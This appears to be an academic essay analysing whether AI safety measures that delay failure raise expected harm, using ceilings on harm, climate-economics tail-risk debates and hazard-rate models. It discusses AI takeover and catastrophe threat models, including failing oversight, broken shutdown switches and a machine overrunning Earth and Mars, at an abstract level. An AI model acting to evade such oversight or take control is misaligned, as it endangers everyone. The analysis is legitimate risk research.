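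The first two curves have no ceiling. The other two have a ceiling of 100 and a terminal threshold at power 10. We would expect a step if human defences held until systems reached a certain level of power and then collapsed.

A real curve would probably keep rising past the terminal threshold, because that is only the lowest power at which a failure can reach the ceiling. Suppose a failure at power 10 had a 10% chance of doing 100 units of harm and otherwise did 20. Its expected severity would be 28, and more power could still raise that figure by making the worst outcome more likely. For simplicity, the examples below assume that every failure at power 10 or above reaches the ceiling.

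### Delays that raise every possible outcome

Suppose a system is equally likely to fail at power 4 or power 8, and a safety measure would raise these power levels to 6 and 12. Expected harm then rises on all four curves: from 60 to 90 on the straight line, from 40 to 90 on the curve that keeps getting steeper, from 60 to 80 on the curve that levels off, and from 10 to 55 on the step.

The chalk in the climber's story works the same way. It raises power at failure, making the system at least as likely to pass any given level of power before it fails. If more power never means less harm, such a measure cannot reduce expected harm, whatever the exact shape of the curve relating harm to power.

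However, expected harm may not rise either. If the system would otherwise fail at power 12 or 20, and the measure changes these to 15 and 40, expected harm stays at 100 on both curves that have a ceiling, and people gain whatever the extra time is worth to them. The same is true of weak systems on the step curve, where moving the possible failures from 4 and 8 to 5 and 9 leaves expected harm at 10. The measure raises expected harm there only if it moves some of the failures past the step.

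### Delays that raise only the average

The Comparison premise requires less than this, only that safety raises the average power at failure. If harm has a ceiling, higher average power at failure does not imply greater expected harm.

Under the curve that levels off, a system that is certain to fail at power 10 would do 100 units of harm. Its developer could put it through a harsh early trial, with an even chance of making it fail at power 2 and do 20 units of harm. If it survives, the developer learns enough to keep it from failing until power 30, when the ceiling limits the harm to 100 units. The trial raises the expected power at failure from 10 to 16 but lowers expected harm from 100 to 60. Without the ceiling, the late failure would do 300 units of harm, and the trial would raise expected harm to 160.

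The careful version of Getting Worse is false here, because the trial has higher expected power but lower expected harm. The other premises hold, since failure is certain, the measure raises expected power, and nobody is proposing something they expect to make things worse. The severity assumption also holds in a weak sense, because harm never falls as power rises on this curve.

One could repair the premise by treating all power above the threshold as equal to the threshold. The late failure would then count as happening at power 10 rather than 30, and the average for the trial would be 6. Ranking by this adjusted average agrees with ranking by harm, so Getting Worse is true again. But Comparison is then false, because the trial lowers the adjusted average from 10 to 6. Using the repaired argument against a safety measure requires showing that the measure raises the adjusted average, which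 is harder than showing that it helps systems last longer.

Cappelen and colleagues offer the fallback that their argument still applies up to a height that might be fatal. The example also shows a problem with this. Suppose the system would otherwise fail at power 8, below the threshold, and do 80 units of harm. The trial doubles its expected power at failure to 16 but reduces expected harm to 60. So the fallback is reliable only if every possible failure, with or without the measure, lies below the threshold.

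This case gives some support to the anti-safety argument's claim that it is better for systems to fail while they are weak, since the trial reduces harm only by making a failure at very low power more likely. The mistake is to use average power to decide which measures make systems fail while they are weak.

### Spreading out the time of failure

Cappelen and colleagues also object to measures that spread out the time of failure without changing its average, because they expect damage to rise steeply the later failure comes. They compare this to a betting game in which the player can lose, in dollars, the square of the number of coin flips so far. A loss certain to come on the tenth flip costs $100. If the loss is equally likely to come on the fifth or the fifteenth flip, the expected cost is $125, the average of $25 and $225.

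This is an instance of a mathematical rule called Jensen's inequality. If a curve showing the harm from each outcome gets steeper as it rises, a straight line joining two points on it lies above the curve. The line's midpoint gives the expected harm from an even chance of the two outcomes, and the point on the curve directly below gives the harm if the outcome halfway between them were certain. Uncertainty therefore raises expected harm. If the curve gets flatter as it rises, the line lies below it, and uncertainty lowers expected harm.

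Climate economists use the same reasoning. For more than 35 years, scientists' estimate of the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide stayed at roughly 1.5°C to 4.5°C. Wagner and Zeckhauser, in *Confronting Deep and Persistent Climate Uncertainty*, point out that this uncertainty makes the expected cost of climate change considerably higher than if people knew that warming would be close to 3°C, because each further degree does more damage than the last. If damage were proportional to the square of the warming, for example, an even chance of 1.5°C or 4.5°C would mean 25% more expected damage than a certain 3°C.

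Near a ceiling, spreading the risk of failure across lower and higher power levels reduces expected harm instead of raising it. On the curve that levels off, a certain failure at power 10 does 100 units of harm, while an even chance of failure at 5 or 15 has an expected harm of 75. The early failure does 50 units less harm than failure at 10, and the late one does no more because harm is already at its maximum. On the sudden step, the same spread reduces expected harm to 55. In the betting game, a player who had only $100 to lose would also do better with the spread, because the late loss would be $100 instead of $225, making the expected loss $62.50.

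That player's position may be the closest to the case of AI, because harm rises ever more steeply with power and then levels off. Whether spreading out the time of failure increases expected harm depends on how powerful the system is and how wide the spread is. If harm is power squared up to a ceiling of 100, a system certain to fail at power 5 does 25 units of harm, while one with an even chance of failing at power 2 or 8 does 34 on average. For a system certain to fail at power 8, which does 64 units, a narrow spread (6 or 10) raises expected harm to 68, but a wider one (4 or 12) lowers it to 58. So Cappelen and colleagues are right about systems well below the threshold, provided that the spread does not reach far beyond it. For systems at or above the threshold, spreading out the time of failure cannot increase expected harm, and reduces it if some failures then come early enough to be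 survivable.

### When the worst outcomes are very unlikely

A ceiling can make an even bigger difference when harm grows as fast as its probability shrinks. Suppose a system has a one-half chance of failing at its first stage, a quarter at its second, an eighth at its third, and so on. A failure kills 2 people at the first stage, 4 at the second and 8 at the third, and the death toll doubles with each later stage. Each stage adds one expected death (½ × 2, ¼ × 4 and so on), and there are infinitely many stages, so the expected number of deaths is infinite.

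Now suppose a safety measure postpones the failure by one stage. It doubles the deaths in every possible case, but the expected number is infinite with or without it. The measure is still worse when the two options are compared case by case, but they can't be ranked by expected harm. So if the harm AI could do has no limit, as Cappelen and colleagues suggest, the expected values their argument relies on may not give a usable ranking.

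A ceiling solves this problem. If no failure can kill more than 1,024 people, the expected number of deaths is 11 without the measure and 20 with it. But the answer depends on the ceiling. If the ceiling is about a million deaths, the expected number without the measure is 21.

Outcomes that together have a one-in-a-million chance can add at most a millionth of the ceiling to expected harm. If the ceiling is the world's population of about eight billion, they can add at most 8,000 deaths, which a decision-maker might reasonably set aside when much larger risks are at stake. If the ceiling is the 10^16 future lives in Bostrom's smallest estimate, they can add as many as ten billion lost lives. With a ceiling that high, a decision-maker can calculate expected harm but still can't ignore very unlikely outcomes.

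### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Economists have argued about this problem since the climate economist Martin Weitzman proved what he called the dismal theorem in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He showed that, under certain conditions, the expected loss from a catastrophe is unlimited even though the worst outcomes are extremely unlikely.

He first argues that to estimate how widely outcomes vary, people have to rely on a limited number of observations that include few or no extreme events. Even if outcomes follow a bell curve, someone who has to estimate its width should give extreme outcomes much more probability than a bell curve would. The bell curve becomes a Student-t distribution, which has a heavy tail. More data thins the tail, but no finite amount removes it.

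The second part is a common assumption in economics that an extra dollar is worth more to people the poorer they are, and that its value grows without limit as their consumption approaches zero. In Weitzman's model, the value of an extra dollar grows exponentially with the scale of the disaster, while the probability of the disaster shrinks much more slowly. The expected value of an extra dollar in the future is therefore infinite. Taken literally, this means people today should give up almost everything to protect future consumption.

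Weitzman did not take the infinite expected value literally. He set a minimum level of consumption, derived from a number, λ, that represents how much people would pay to reduce the risk of losing civilisation. If λ is 1,000, for example, society would give up a thousandth of its consumption to remove a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. In the theorem, the expected value of an extra dollar grows without limit as λ does. It is finite for any particular λ, but nobody knows what λ should be.

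The choice of λ matters a great deal. Weitzman calculates that if λ is 1,000 and there is a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life, people should be willing to give up about 83% of their consumption to avoid it. With the same formula, they should be willing to give up about 33% if λ is 100 and about 98% if λ is 10,000. Because the probability is fixed at 0.5%, these figures do not depend on a heavy tail. They differ only because λ sets how bad the worst outcome is.

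### Putting a cap on the loss

The economist William Nordhaus concluded in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem applied to far fewer cases than Weitzman suggested, though he accepted that Weitzman had made an important point about how to choose probability distributions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he objected in particular to the assumption that zero consumption is infinitely bad. If it were, people would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that could wipe them out, however small the chance of a collision. But societies tolerate tiny risks of disaster when prevention is extremely expensive.

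Nordhaus also showed that the expected loss can be finite even when the tail is heavy. In his simplified version, k measures how quickly very low levels of consumption become unlikely, and α measures how strongly people dislike such levels. The expected loss is finite if α is less than k + 2. The tail is heavy both when α = 2.5 and k = 1.5 and when α = 3.5 and k = 1, but the expected loss is finite in the first case and infinite in the second.

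He also argues that the worst outcomes matter to a choice of policy only if policy can change them. If the expected loss from asteroids were infinite but no policy could stop the largest ones, those asteroids would make no difference to which policy was best. Similarly, AI failures above the terminal threshold do not count against a safety measure if they would be just as bad, and just as likely, without it.

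Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, examined what happens when the value of an extra unit of consumption has an upper limit. He compared two probability distributions for global warming that both give about a 10% chance of more than 4.5°C. The thin-tailed distribution gives a 0.7% chance of more than 10°C, and the heavy-tailed one gives a 4.1% chance. In his model, 10°C of warming destroys 91% of consumption. The table uses his formulas to show the expected value of an extra unit of consumption, where 1 is its value without warming.

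| Warming at which the value stops rising | Thin tail | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10°C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 15°C | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| 30°C | 13.0 | 27.6 |
| Never | 13.0 | Infinite |

Raising the cap above 10°C hardly changes the expected value if the tail is thin, but keeps increasing it if the tail is heavy. If the cap is low, the thin-tailed distribution is worse because it gives a higher chance of moderate warming (36% for more than 2°C, compared with 23%). Pindyck concludes that we can learn little about how much to spend on prevention just from knowing whether a distribution has a heavy tail, and that someone also has to decide how bad the worst outcomes are.

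Weitzman anticipated this kind of objection in his original paper. He writes that putting a limit on the loss easily replaces infinity with a finite number, but that the number then depends on a limit nobody really understands. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) agrees that nobody would really pay an infinite amount to avoid a climate catastrophe. He treats the infinity as a warning that assumptions about extreme outcomes can decide the result of the analysis. He wants economists to try many different assumptions and tell policymakers openly how much the results vary.

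A ceiling on harm makes expected harm finite, as the critics say, but when the tail is heavy, the size of the expected harm depends largely on where the ceiling is set. This is a problem for the anti-safety argument, because the ceilings people propose for AI differ so much. Two people who agree about every probability could still disagree about whether a delay is acceptable if one counts only deaths and the other counts every life that could have followed.

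### War deaths and the size of the world's population

People who know where the ceiling is can use it to improve their estimates. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) did this for wars, which cannot kill more people than there are in the world. They collected estimates for 565 conflicts since the year 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people, including a few cases of mass killing by dictatorships. They scaled the death tolls to the world's 2015 population of 7.2 billion. On that scale, the 73 million deaths in their middle estimate for the Second World War become about 228 million.

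The tail of these data is so heavy that the usual statistical methods imply an infinite average death toll, which is impossible because the population is finite. Averaging the recorded death tolls would also be misleading. The largest conflict on record relative to population, in China in the third century, killed about 19% of the people then alive. A worse war could happen, but an average of past wars doesn't account for it.

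Cirillo and Taleb work around this problem in three steps. First, they stretch the scale so that it no longer has an upper limit. This hardly changes the tolls of past wars. For example, 228 million deaths become about 231 million. Larger tolls increase more. Half the world's population, 3.6 billion, becomes about 5 billion, 99% becomes about 33 billion, and the whole population becomes infinity. Next, they fit a standard heavy-tailed distribution to the stretched figures. Finally, they convert this distribution back to the original scale, where no war can kill more than 7.2 billion people, and calculate its average, which they call the shadow mean.

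For conflicts that killed at least 145,000 people, adjusted for population, the recorded average is 17.7 million deaths and the shadow mean is 36.9 million, about twice as high. With other minimum death tolls, the shadow mean is between 1.85 and 2.9 times the recorded average. Without the population adjustment, it is between 1.6 and 7.5 times as high. Taleb and Cirillo conclude more generally, in a chapter of *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), that the observed average does not estimate the true one with data like these.

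The exact height of the ceiling matters little. Raising it by 25%, from 7.2 billion to 9 billion, raises the shadow mean by only about 9%, to 40.4 million. Cirillo and Taleb also tested whether errors in the historical records could explain the heavy tail. They repeatedly removed up to a tenth of the larger conflicts at random, and in more than 99% of trials the tail was still heavy enough to imply an infinite average. They could not test whether the pattern continues beyond the worst war on record, as the shadow mean assumes.

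Long gaps between disasters make such averages even harder to judge. In the unadjusted data, wars that killed at least 5 million people were about 93 years apart on average, so several decades without one is weak evidence that the danger has fallen. The record of AI failures is much shorter and contains nothing near the scale of those wars. If AI failures also have a heavy tail, the average harm they have done so far is probably well below the harm people should expect. But nobody can yet calculate a shadow mean for AI, because there are no large failures to fit a tail to.

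## What it is worth to postpone or prevent one catastrophe when others may follow

Suppose an AI system is bound to kill everyone one day, and a safety measure can only change the date. The measure cannot make the catastrophe deadlier, because it already kills everyone. But the measure can still do good by giving people more time to live.

If the world's population stays at eight billion, a ten-year delay adds 80 billion years of life. People alive now would live only about 77 billion of those years, because at present death rates about 620 million of them would die of other causes during the decade. Children not yet born would live the rest.

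A death toll does not measure the benefit of postponement. If the population grew from eight billion to nine billion by the later date, the postponed catastrophe would kill a billion more people, but that would be an absurd reason to prefer the earlier one. A catastrophe takes away the rest of people's lives, so when the end is certain, years of life are a better measure than deaths. Bostrom's estimate of 10^16 future lives does not affect this choice, because a certain catastrophe rules out those lives whatever its date.

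Delay would not be worthwhile if the extra years were miserable, or if they let a system cause far more suffering when the catastrophe came. The case for delay therefore depends on there being a limit to suffering as well as to deaths.

### The village, the town and the city

Cappelen and colleagues describe a terrorist example in which someone can save a village of 2,000 people but not a town of 30,000 or a city of 400,000. They call the view behind it point-of-no-return holism. They agree that the person should save the village, but give two reasons why AI may be different.

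The final disaster is not certain. A superintelligent system might take no more interest in people than people take in ants. In the terrorist example, losing the village might lead the town to improve its security, so that the later attack fails.

Uncertainty alone does not change the answer. If the town has a 70% chance of destruction whatever happens to the village, saving the village still saves 2,000 people. The possibility that AI is indifferent to people does not change the answer either, unless small accidents somehow make that indifference more likely. The answer depends on whether losing the village protects anyone else. To save more lives than it took, the village's destruction would have to cut the chance of an attack on the town by about 7 percentage points, or the chance of attacks on both the town and the city by about half a point.

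For AI, the required effect is far smaller. An accident that killed 10,000 people would save lives on balance if it reduced the chance of a catastrophe killing eight billion by slightly more than one in a million. This answer could be decisive, but only if early accidents change later policy. It also weakens the case against safety measures, because if people can avoid the final catastrophe, a safety measure might help them do so. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen and colleagues examine four ways humanity might survive, two of which involve a plateau in AI development. Postponing the catastrophe would leave more time for one of them to happen.

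The other reason is that preventing accidents might attract investment and bring the final catastrophe forward. Suppose the catastrophe is 20 years away. Preventing an accident that would kill 10,000 people today gives each of them 20 more years, or 200,000 years of life in total. Bringing the catastrophe forward by 13 minutes would shorten the lives of eight billion people by the same total.

This is a serious objection to preventing small accidents, but it assumes that time before the end is valuable. If it is, a safety measure that postponed the end by 13 minutes would be worth as much as saving those 10,000 people. Cappelen and colleagues claim only that the overall effect of such measures is unclear, which is fair, because it depends on whether a particular measure hastens or delays the final catastrophe.

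### A constant risk in every century

Nobody knows the date of a final catastrophe, so it is more realistic to suppose some risk of one in every century. In *High Risk, Low Reward*, Thorstad (2023) uses a simple model to calculate the value of removing that risk for one century. In the model, each century that humanity survives has the same value, v. The hazard rate, r, is the constant probability that catastrophe strikes in a given century if it has not struck before. Every catastrophe causes extinction, so nothing of value follows it.

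Humanity has a probability of 1 − r of surviving this century, (1 − r)² of surviving the next one too, and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

With a 20% risk per century, the future is worth four centuries. With a 0.1% risk, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that people could remove all of this century's risk but none of the risk after that. They would be certain to get this century, and each later century would be one step easier to reach. The future would be worth

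v + v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v/r.

The gain is v/r − v(1 − r)/r, which equals v. Removing the risk therefore adds the value of one century, whatever the level of risk.

A higher risk per century makes it more likely that prevention is needed, but it also shortens the future that prevention would save. At a risk of 20%, there is a one-in-five chance of saving a future expected to last five centuries, compared with a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a thousand centuries at 0.1%. Another catastrophe will come eventually in either case, so removing this century's risk delays catastrophe by an average of one century.

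That century is 800 billion years of life for eight billion people, which is a lot by ordinary standards. But Thorstad disputes the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, so that even a minute reduction outweighs almost anything else. In his model, removing a trillionth of this century's risk is worth a trillionth of those years, or about ten months of one person's life. If this century's risk were 20% and surviving it guaranteed 10^16 future lives, the same reduction would be worth 2,000 lives.

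Thorstad also tries more generous assumptions. Suppose every century carries a 20% risk. If the value of a century rises in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, removing this century's risk is worth five centuries like the present one. It is worth 45 if value rises with the square of that number, and about 605 if value rises with the cube, as it might if people spread through space in every direction. But in each case, a higher risk in every century makes removing this century's risk less valuable. And if the value of each century stays constant, even cutting the risk from 20% to 18% in every future century is worth only five ninths of a century.

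### If the danger passes

If risk is high now but will soon fall for good, preventing a catastrophe could be worth far more than one century, because surviving the dangerous period would give humanity access to a long and fairly safe future. The astronomer Carl Sagan called such a period the "time of perils".

The table applies Thorstad's formula to a 20% risk per century that lasts for some time and then falls permanently. It shows how many centuries' worth of value people gain by removing all of this century's risk.

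| Risk per century after the danger passes | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16 | 3.6 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 28 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| 0.01% | 1,600 | 270 | 30 | 1.0 |

For preventing one catastrophe to be worth a great deal, the period of danger has to be short as well as temporary. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend with a person who faces that chance every day for a year. The first person has a 64% chance of surviving to Monday and can then expect a long life, so reducing the weekend's risks is worth a lot of effort. The second will almost certainly die within the year even if they survive today, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

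We can conclude little from the fact that a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. At a constant risk of 0.01% per century, it would take 10,000 centuries on average to arrive. If the risk kept falling quickly enough, the catastrophe might never happen.

Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so soon. Some people expect humanity to grow wiser, for example by uniting and so caring more about threats to everyone. He replies that several large countries already contain a substantial share of the world's people, so he thinks unity would make survival at most 20 times as important to those countries. The argument needs risk to fall by a much larger factor. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in a 2020 economic model, argued that richer societies would spend more on safety because they would have more to lose and less use for extra consumption. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as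 the source of danger, while most people who think the risk is high worry about new technology. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety.

Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord estimates the existential risk from natural causes at one in 10,000 over the next century, compared with one in six from all causes. A machine that could take over the Earth could probably defeat a colony on Mars too. In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a critique of Thorstad, Rendall (2024) shares the worry that humanity will not survive in the long run without "a real game-changer".

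Thorstad sets aside the argument that AI itself could end the danger, for instance if a single authority used it to control every other risk. That is a large omission when AI is the risk in question, because the first few decades of powerful AI might settle whether the danger ever ends. Removing this century's risk can also be worth a lot to someone who isn't confident that the danger will end. Someone who gives a 1% chance to the most favourable case in the table, and otherwise expects a 20% risk in every century, should value removing this century's risk at about 17 centuries. Nearly all of that value comes from the 1% chance.

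### People who would die waiting

A measure that makes AI safer without slowing its development adds time before a catastrophe and lets people keep the benefits of AI. A pause also postpones those benefits, and some people will die before receiving them.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates this loss only for people alive now. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, rather than to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

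In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it arrives safely, they keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If the chance that it kills everyone is x, launching it now raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%. If a safe arrival gave people only 60 more years instead of 1,400, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

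People could also wait while researchers make the system safer. The table gives some of Bostrom's results for how long they should wait, before he adjusts for quality of life or for caring less about the distant future.

| Yearly reduction in the remaining risk | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
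| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If the initial risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting one year lowers it to 18%. The chance of a safe launch rises from 80% to 82%, a relative improvement of 2.5%. In the model, 2.5% of people die during that year, which roughly cancels the benefit of waiting. If the initial risk is 50%, the same rate of progress raises the chance of a safe launch from 50% to 55%, a relative improvement of 10%, and waiting is clearly worthwhile.

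But the assumed death rate is too high for short delays. Bostrom turns 40 remaining years into a constant one-in-forty chance of dying each year, which would mean 200 million deaths a year among eight billion people. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the population. At that rate, waiting a year at a 20% risk would gain about three times as much as it lost. The death rate would rise as today's population aged, but the model still understates the case for waiting a year or two.

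Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. In his more detailed models, the best course is therefore often to build the system quickly, then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. He warns that a badly planned pause could push the work into secret or military projects, or become permanent. He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

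Nobody has measured how much a delay would improve safety. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company whose most advanced system would be about 57 times as dangerous as a proposed monthly limit allows. If the company put all its computing power into safety research, it would need at least 17 months to bring the danger down to the limit, or about 34 if the research were half as productive. Gan also separates the danger of using a system, which builds up every month, from the danger of developing a stronger one. Slowing down adds months of danger from existing systems without making each advance safer, unless researchers use the time to improve safety.

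### What Bostrom's calculation leaves out

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects that Bostrom ignores both future generations and what people alive today want. He doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

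Bostrom's surgery comparison hides this problem, because a patient chooses whether to risk their own life, while a company that launched superintelligence would be choosing for everyone. The problem is clearer in a footnote to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where the probability of disaster can also stand for the expected fraction of people who die. On that reading, the simplest model implies that a launch certain to kill 96% of people would be worthwhile if the remaining 4% lived for 1,400 years.

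One reader of the online version argued that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to risk everything on slim chances of immortality, and that humanity might not have survived. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse a view that counts only existing people, but thinks it deserves some weight. He added that governments, too, spend much more on present citizens than on people who might live in the distant future.

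*Optimal Timing* and its critics disagree mainly about what a catastrophe would destroy. An earlier analysis, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, but that people concerned only with their own survival should accept a higher one. Bostrom's threshold is much higher still, at 97%, because his model counts only the present population's remaining years as a loss and weighs them against a gain of over a thousand extra years per person.

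### Weighing the benefits against a final catastrophe

Some people defend AI safety work by arguing that AI's benefits could outweigh even a terrible end. Cappelen and colleagues call this net-positive-impact holism, and compare it to a climber's view that the achievement is worth a fatal fall. AI might cure dreadful diseases or prevent a nuclear disaster before any catastrophe of its own. On this view, a safety measure that keeps AI working longer can do more good than harm, even if the eventual failure is worse.

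They reply that the calculation is too speculative. An AI system that could cure cancer could also create a horrific virus, and one that lengthened people's lives could make those lives miserable. They say they have no strong views on whether the good would outweigh the bad, but they think it dangerous to gamble that it would.

The benefits are uncertain, but so are the harms, and the anti-safety argument needs an estimate of the harms too. People can compare two uncertain quantities if both have limits. Suppose AI would give eight billion people an average of four more healthy years, or 32 billion years in total. If the worst catastrophe took away their remaining 40 years each, or 320 billion in total, the benefits would outweigh any risk of it below 10%. These figures could be badly wrong, but people could argue about them and improve them.

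*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, a forum post, argues that if AI systems killed everyone, they would probably build a civilisation of their own, so the loss would be limited to eight billion lives rather than the whole future. On that basis, the post accepts a one-year delay to reduce the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay to reduce it by one. The arithmetic supports both judgements. A ten-point reduction saves 800 million lives in expectation, far more than the 62 million people who die in a year. A one-point reduction saves 80 million, far fewer than the 620 million who die in a decade.

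The limit holds only if the machines' civilisation would be worth having, which many people would deny, especially if the machines were not conscious. According to the post, critics must also show that a delay would make a lasting difference, rather than just postpone a transition to AI control that would happen anyway. That demand is fair because, as in Thorstad's model, a delay that leaves the long-term odds unchanged is worth only the time it adds.

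If the catastrophe would instead destroy 10^16 future lives, a one-year delay would be worth 62 million deaths as long as it reduced the risk by more than about six in a billion. Nobody can estimate the effect of a policy that precisely, so the decision would depend almost entirely on whether the delay reduced the risk at all. If harm has no upper limit, the expected harm may be infinite, and no finite benefit could outweigh it. If the possible benefits are unlimited too, the expected benefit may also be infinite, and subtracting one infinity from the other gives no answer.

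## How reliable safety must be, with and without a ceiling on harm

The Certain Failure premise may be false. If a safety measure might prevent failure permanently, people have to weigh that chance against the greater harm a delayed failure would cause.

Suppose that without the safety measure, a system will fail early and do harm A. With the measure, it has a chance s of never failing, and otherwise it fails later and does greater harm, B. The expected harm with the measure is (1 − s) × B, which is less than A if s is greater than 1 − A/B.

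| Deaths if the system fails early | Deaths if it fails later | Chance of never failing that would justify the measure |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 200,000 | More than 90% |
| 20,000 | 8 billion | More than 99.99975% |
| 800 million | 8 billion | More than 90% |
| 8 billion | 8 billion | Any chance at all |

If the harm from a later failure has no limit, any imperfect safety measure is too unreliable for some delays. A ceiling on harm limits how reliable a measure must be, but the required reliability may still be very high. A failure that kills 20,000 people is so much less severe than extinction that a measure that prevented it but risked causing extinction later would have to work almost perfectly. The requirement disappears only when the early failure would already reach the ceiling.

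These figures also depend on nothing worse following the early failure. If a deadlier failure would follow it anyway, A should include the harm from both, and a much less reliable measure would be worthwhile.

### Harm that keeps doubling

Many optimists about safety expect it to make disasters much rarer. Cappelen and colleagues call this "simple optimism" and think it does not answer their argument, because a rarer disaster also comes later. The view that would answer it, which they call "Optimistic Optimism", is that safety improves so much faster than danger grows that expected harm falls over time.

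How fast safety has to improve depends on how bad failures can get. Under the assumption that Cappelen and colleagues call High Danger, the possible harm becomes extremely large as systems grow more powerful, but it may still have a ceiling. If it has no ceiling, which they call Arbitrary Danger, they conclude that safety measures must come "arbitrarily close to perfect".

If severity doubles each year, the chance of failure has to fall by more than half each year for expected harm to fall.

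The table starts with a 1% chance of a failure that does as much harm as 10,000 deaths. Each year after that, the severity doubles and the chance of failure falls by 40%.

| Year | Chance of failure that year | Expected harm with no ceiling | Expected harm with a ceiling of 8 billion deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 1 in 17,000 | 620 | 620 |
| 19 | 1 in 1.6 million | 3,200 | 3,200 |
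| 30 | 1 in 450 million | 24,000 | 18 |

Without a ceiling, expected harm would grow to 240 times its starting level over 30 years even if the chance of failure fell by 40% every year, which would be an extraordinary achievement. With the ceiling, severity stops growing in year 20, and from then on any fall in the chance of failure, even 1% a year, reduces expected harm.

But the ceiling makes no difference until severity reaches it. If the ceiling were 10^16 future lives, Bostrom's smallest estimate, severity would keep doubling for 40 years, and expected harm would rise to the equivalent of about 130,000 deaths a year before it began to fall.

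### Fallible people, small targets and Superman

The three obstacles to Optimism (Bottlenecking, the Perfection Barrier and Equilibrium Fluctuation) also appear in *AI Survival Stories*, where Cappelen and colleagues treat the worst outcome as fixed because it is the destruction of humanity. Comparing the two papers helps show how much each obstacle depends on unlimited harm.

Bottlenecking limits how reliable safety can become in practice. A person supervising an AI system that controls weapons may miss the signs of an attack, a shutdown switch may not work, and the people who write the regulations and the monitoring software make mistakes.

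If harm has no ceiling, any such limit on reliability is disastrous, because even a fixed one-in-a-billion chance of failure per year would eventually push expected harm above any given number. With a ceiling of eight billion deaths, the same chance adds at most eight expected deaths a year. Bottlenecking then no longer makes the expected harm unmanageable, but it still prevents the yearly risk from falling to zero.

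Because of the Perfection Barrier, each further improvement in safety is harder than the last. A ceiling on harm makes it more reasonable to stop improving at some point. When the worst outcome is eight billion deaths, cutting its probability from 1% to 0.1% prevents 72 million deaths in expectation. The next tenfold cut prevents 7.2 million, and the one after that 720,000. If severity kept growing, a later cut could prevent as much expected harm as an earlier one, or more, and there might never be a good time to stop.

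In *AI Survival Stories*, though, safety must be near-perfect mainly because it has to last so long. Small risks build up over thousands of years, and techniques that worked on older systems may not work on more powerful ones. A ceiling on harm doesn't reduce either problem.

Cappelen and colleagues use an argument they call Equilibrium Fluctuation to answer the optimistic objection that powerful AI systems will help people make AI safe. They imagine Superman and his enemy Lex Luthor both growing stronger. Superman may be stronger most of the time, but if Luthor ever gets ahead, the result will be a disaster, and the later this happens, the worse the disaster will be.

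Once Luthor is strong enough to destroy everything, later disasters can't be any worse, but this ceiling on harm doesn't stop him from getting ahead.

Whether Luthor is certain to catch up with Superman depends on how Superman's lead changes. Suppose Superman starts ten points ahead and his lead grows or shrinks by one point each year. If it is equally likely to grow or shrink, Luthor is certain to catch up eventually. If it has a 60% chance of growing each year, Luthor's chance of ever catching up is (40/60)^10, or about 1.7%. Equilibrium Fluctuation therefore supports Certain Failure if safety only keeps pace with danger, but not if safety's lead tends to grow.

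### How small risks add up

A ceiling limits the harm one failure can do, but not the probability that a failure eventually happens. At a constant hazard rate of 0.1% a year, humanity's chance of surviving 1,000 years is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%.

A danger that starts higher but keeps shrinking can be much less serious in the long run than a constant one. The table compares the constant rate with two rates that start at 1%. One falls by 5% each year (1%, 0.95%, 0.9025% and so on). The other is 1% divided by the number of the year (1%, 0.5%, 0.33% and so on).

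| Hazard rate | Chance of surviving 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | For all time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | 0 |
| 1%, falling by 5% of itself each year | 82% | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| 1% divided by the number of the year | 95% | 93% | 91% | 0 |

The constant rate is safer than the rate that falls by 5% for about the first 200 years, and more dangerous after that.

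These results follow from a general condition. Humanity has some chance of surviving forever if the yearly hazard rates add up to a finite number and none of them is 100%, and no chance otherwise. The chance of surviving a series of years is (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)…, where r₁ is the hazard rate in the first year, r₂ in the second, and so on. If the rates are small, this product is close to e^(−H), where H is the sum of the rates, which is above zero only if H is finite.

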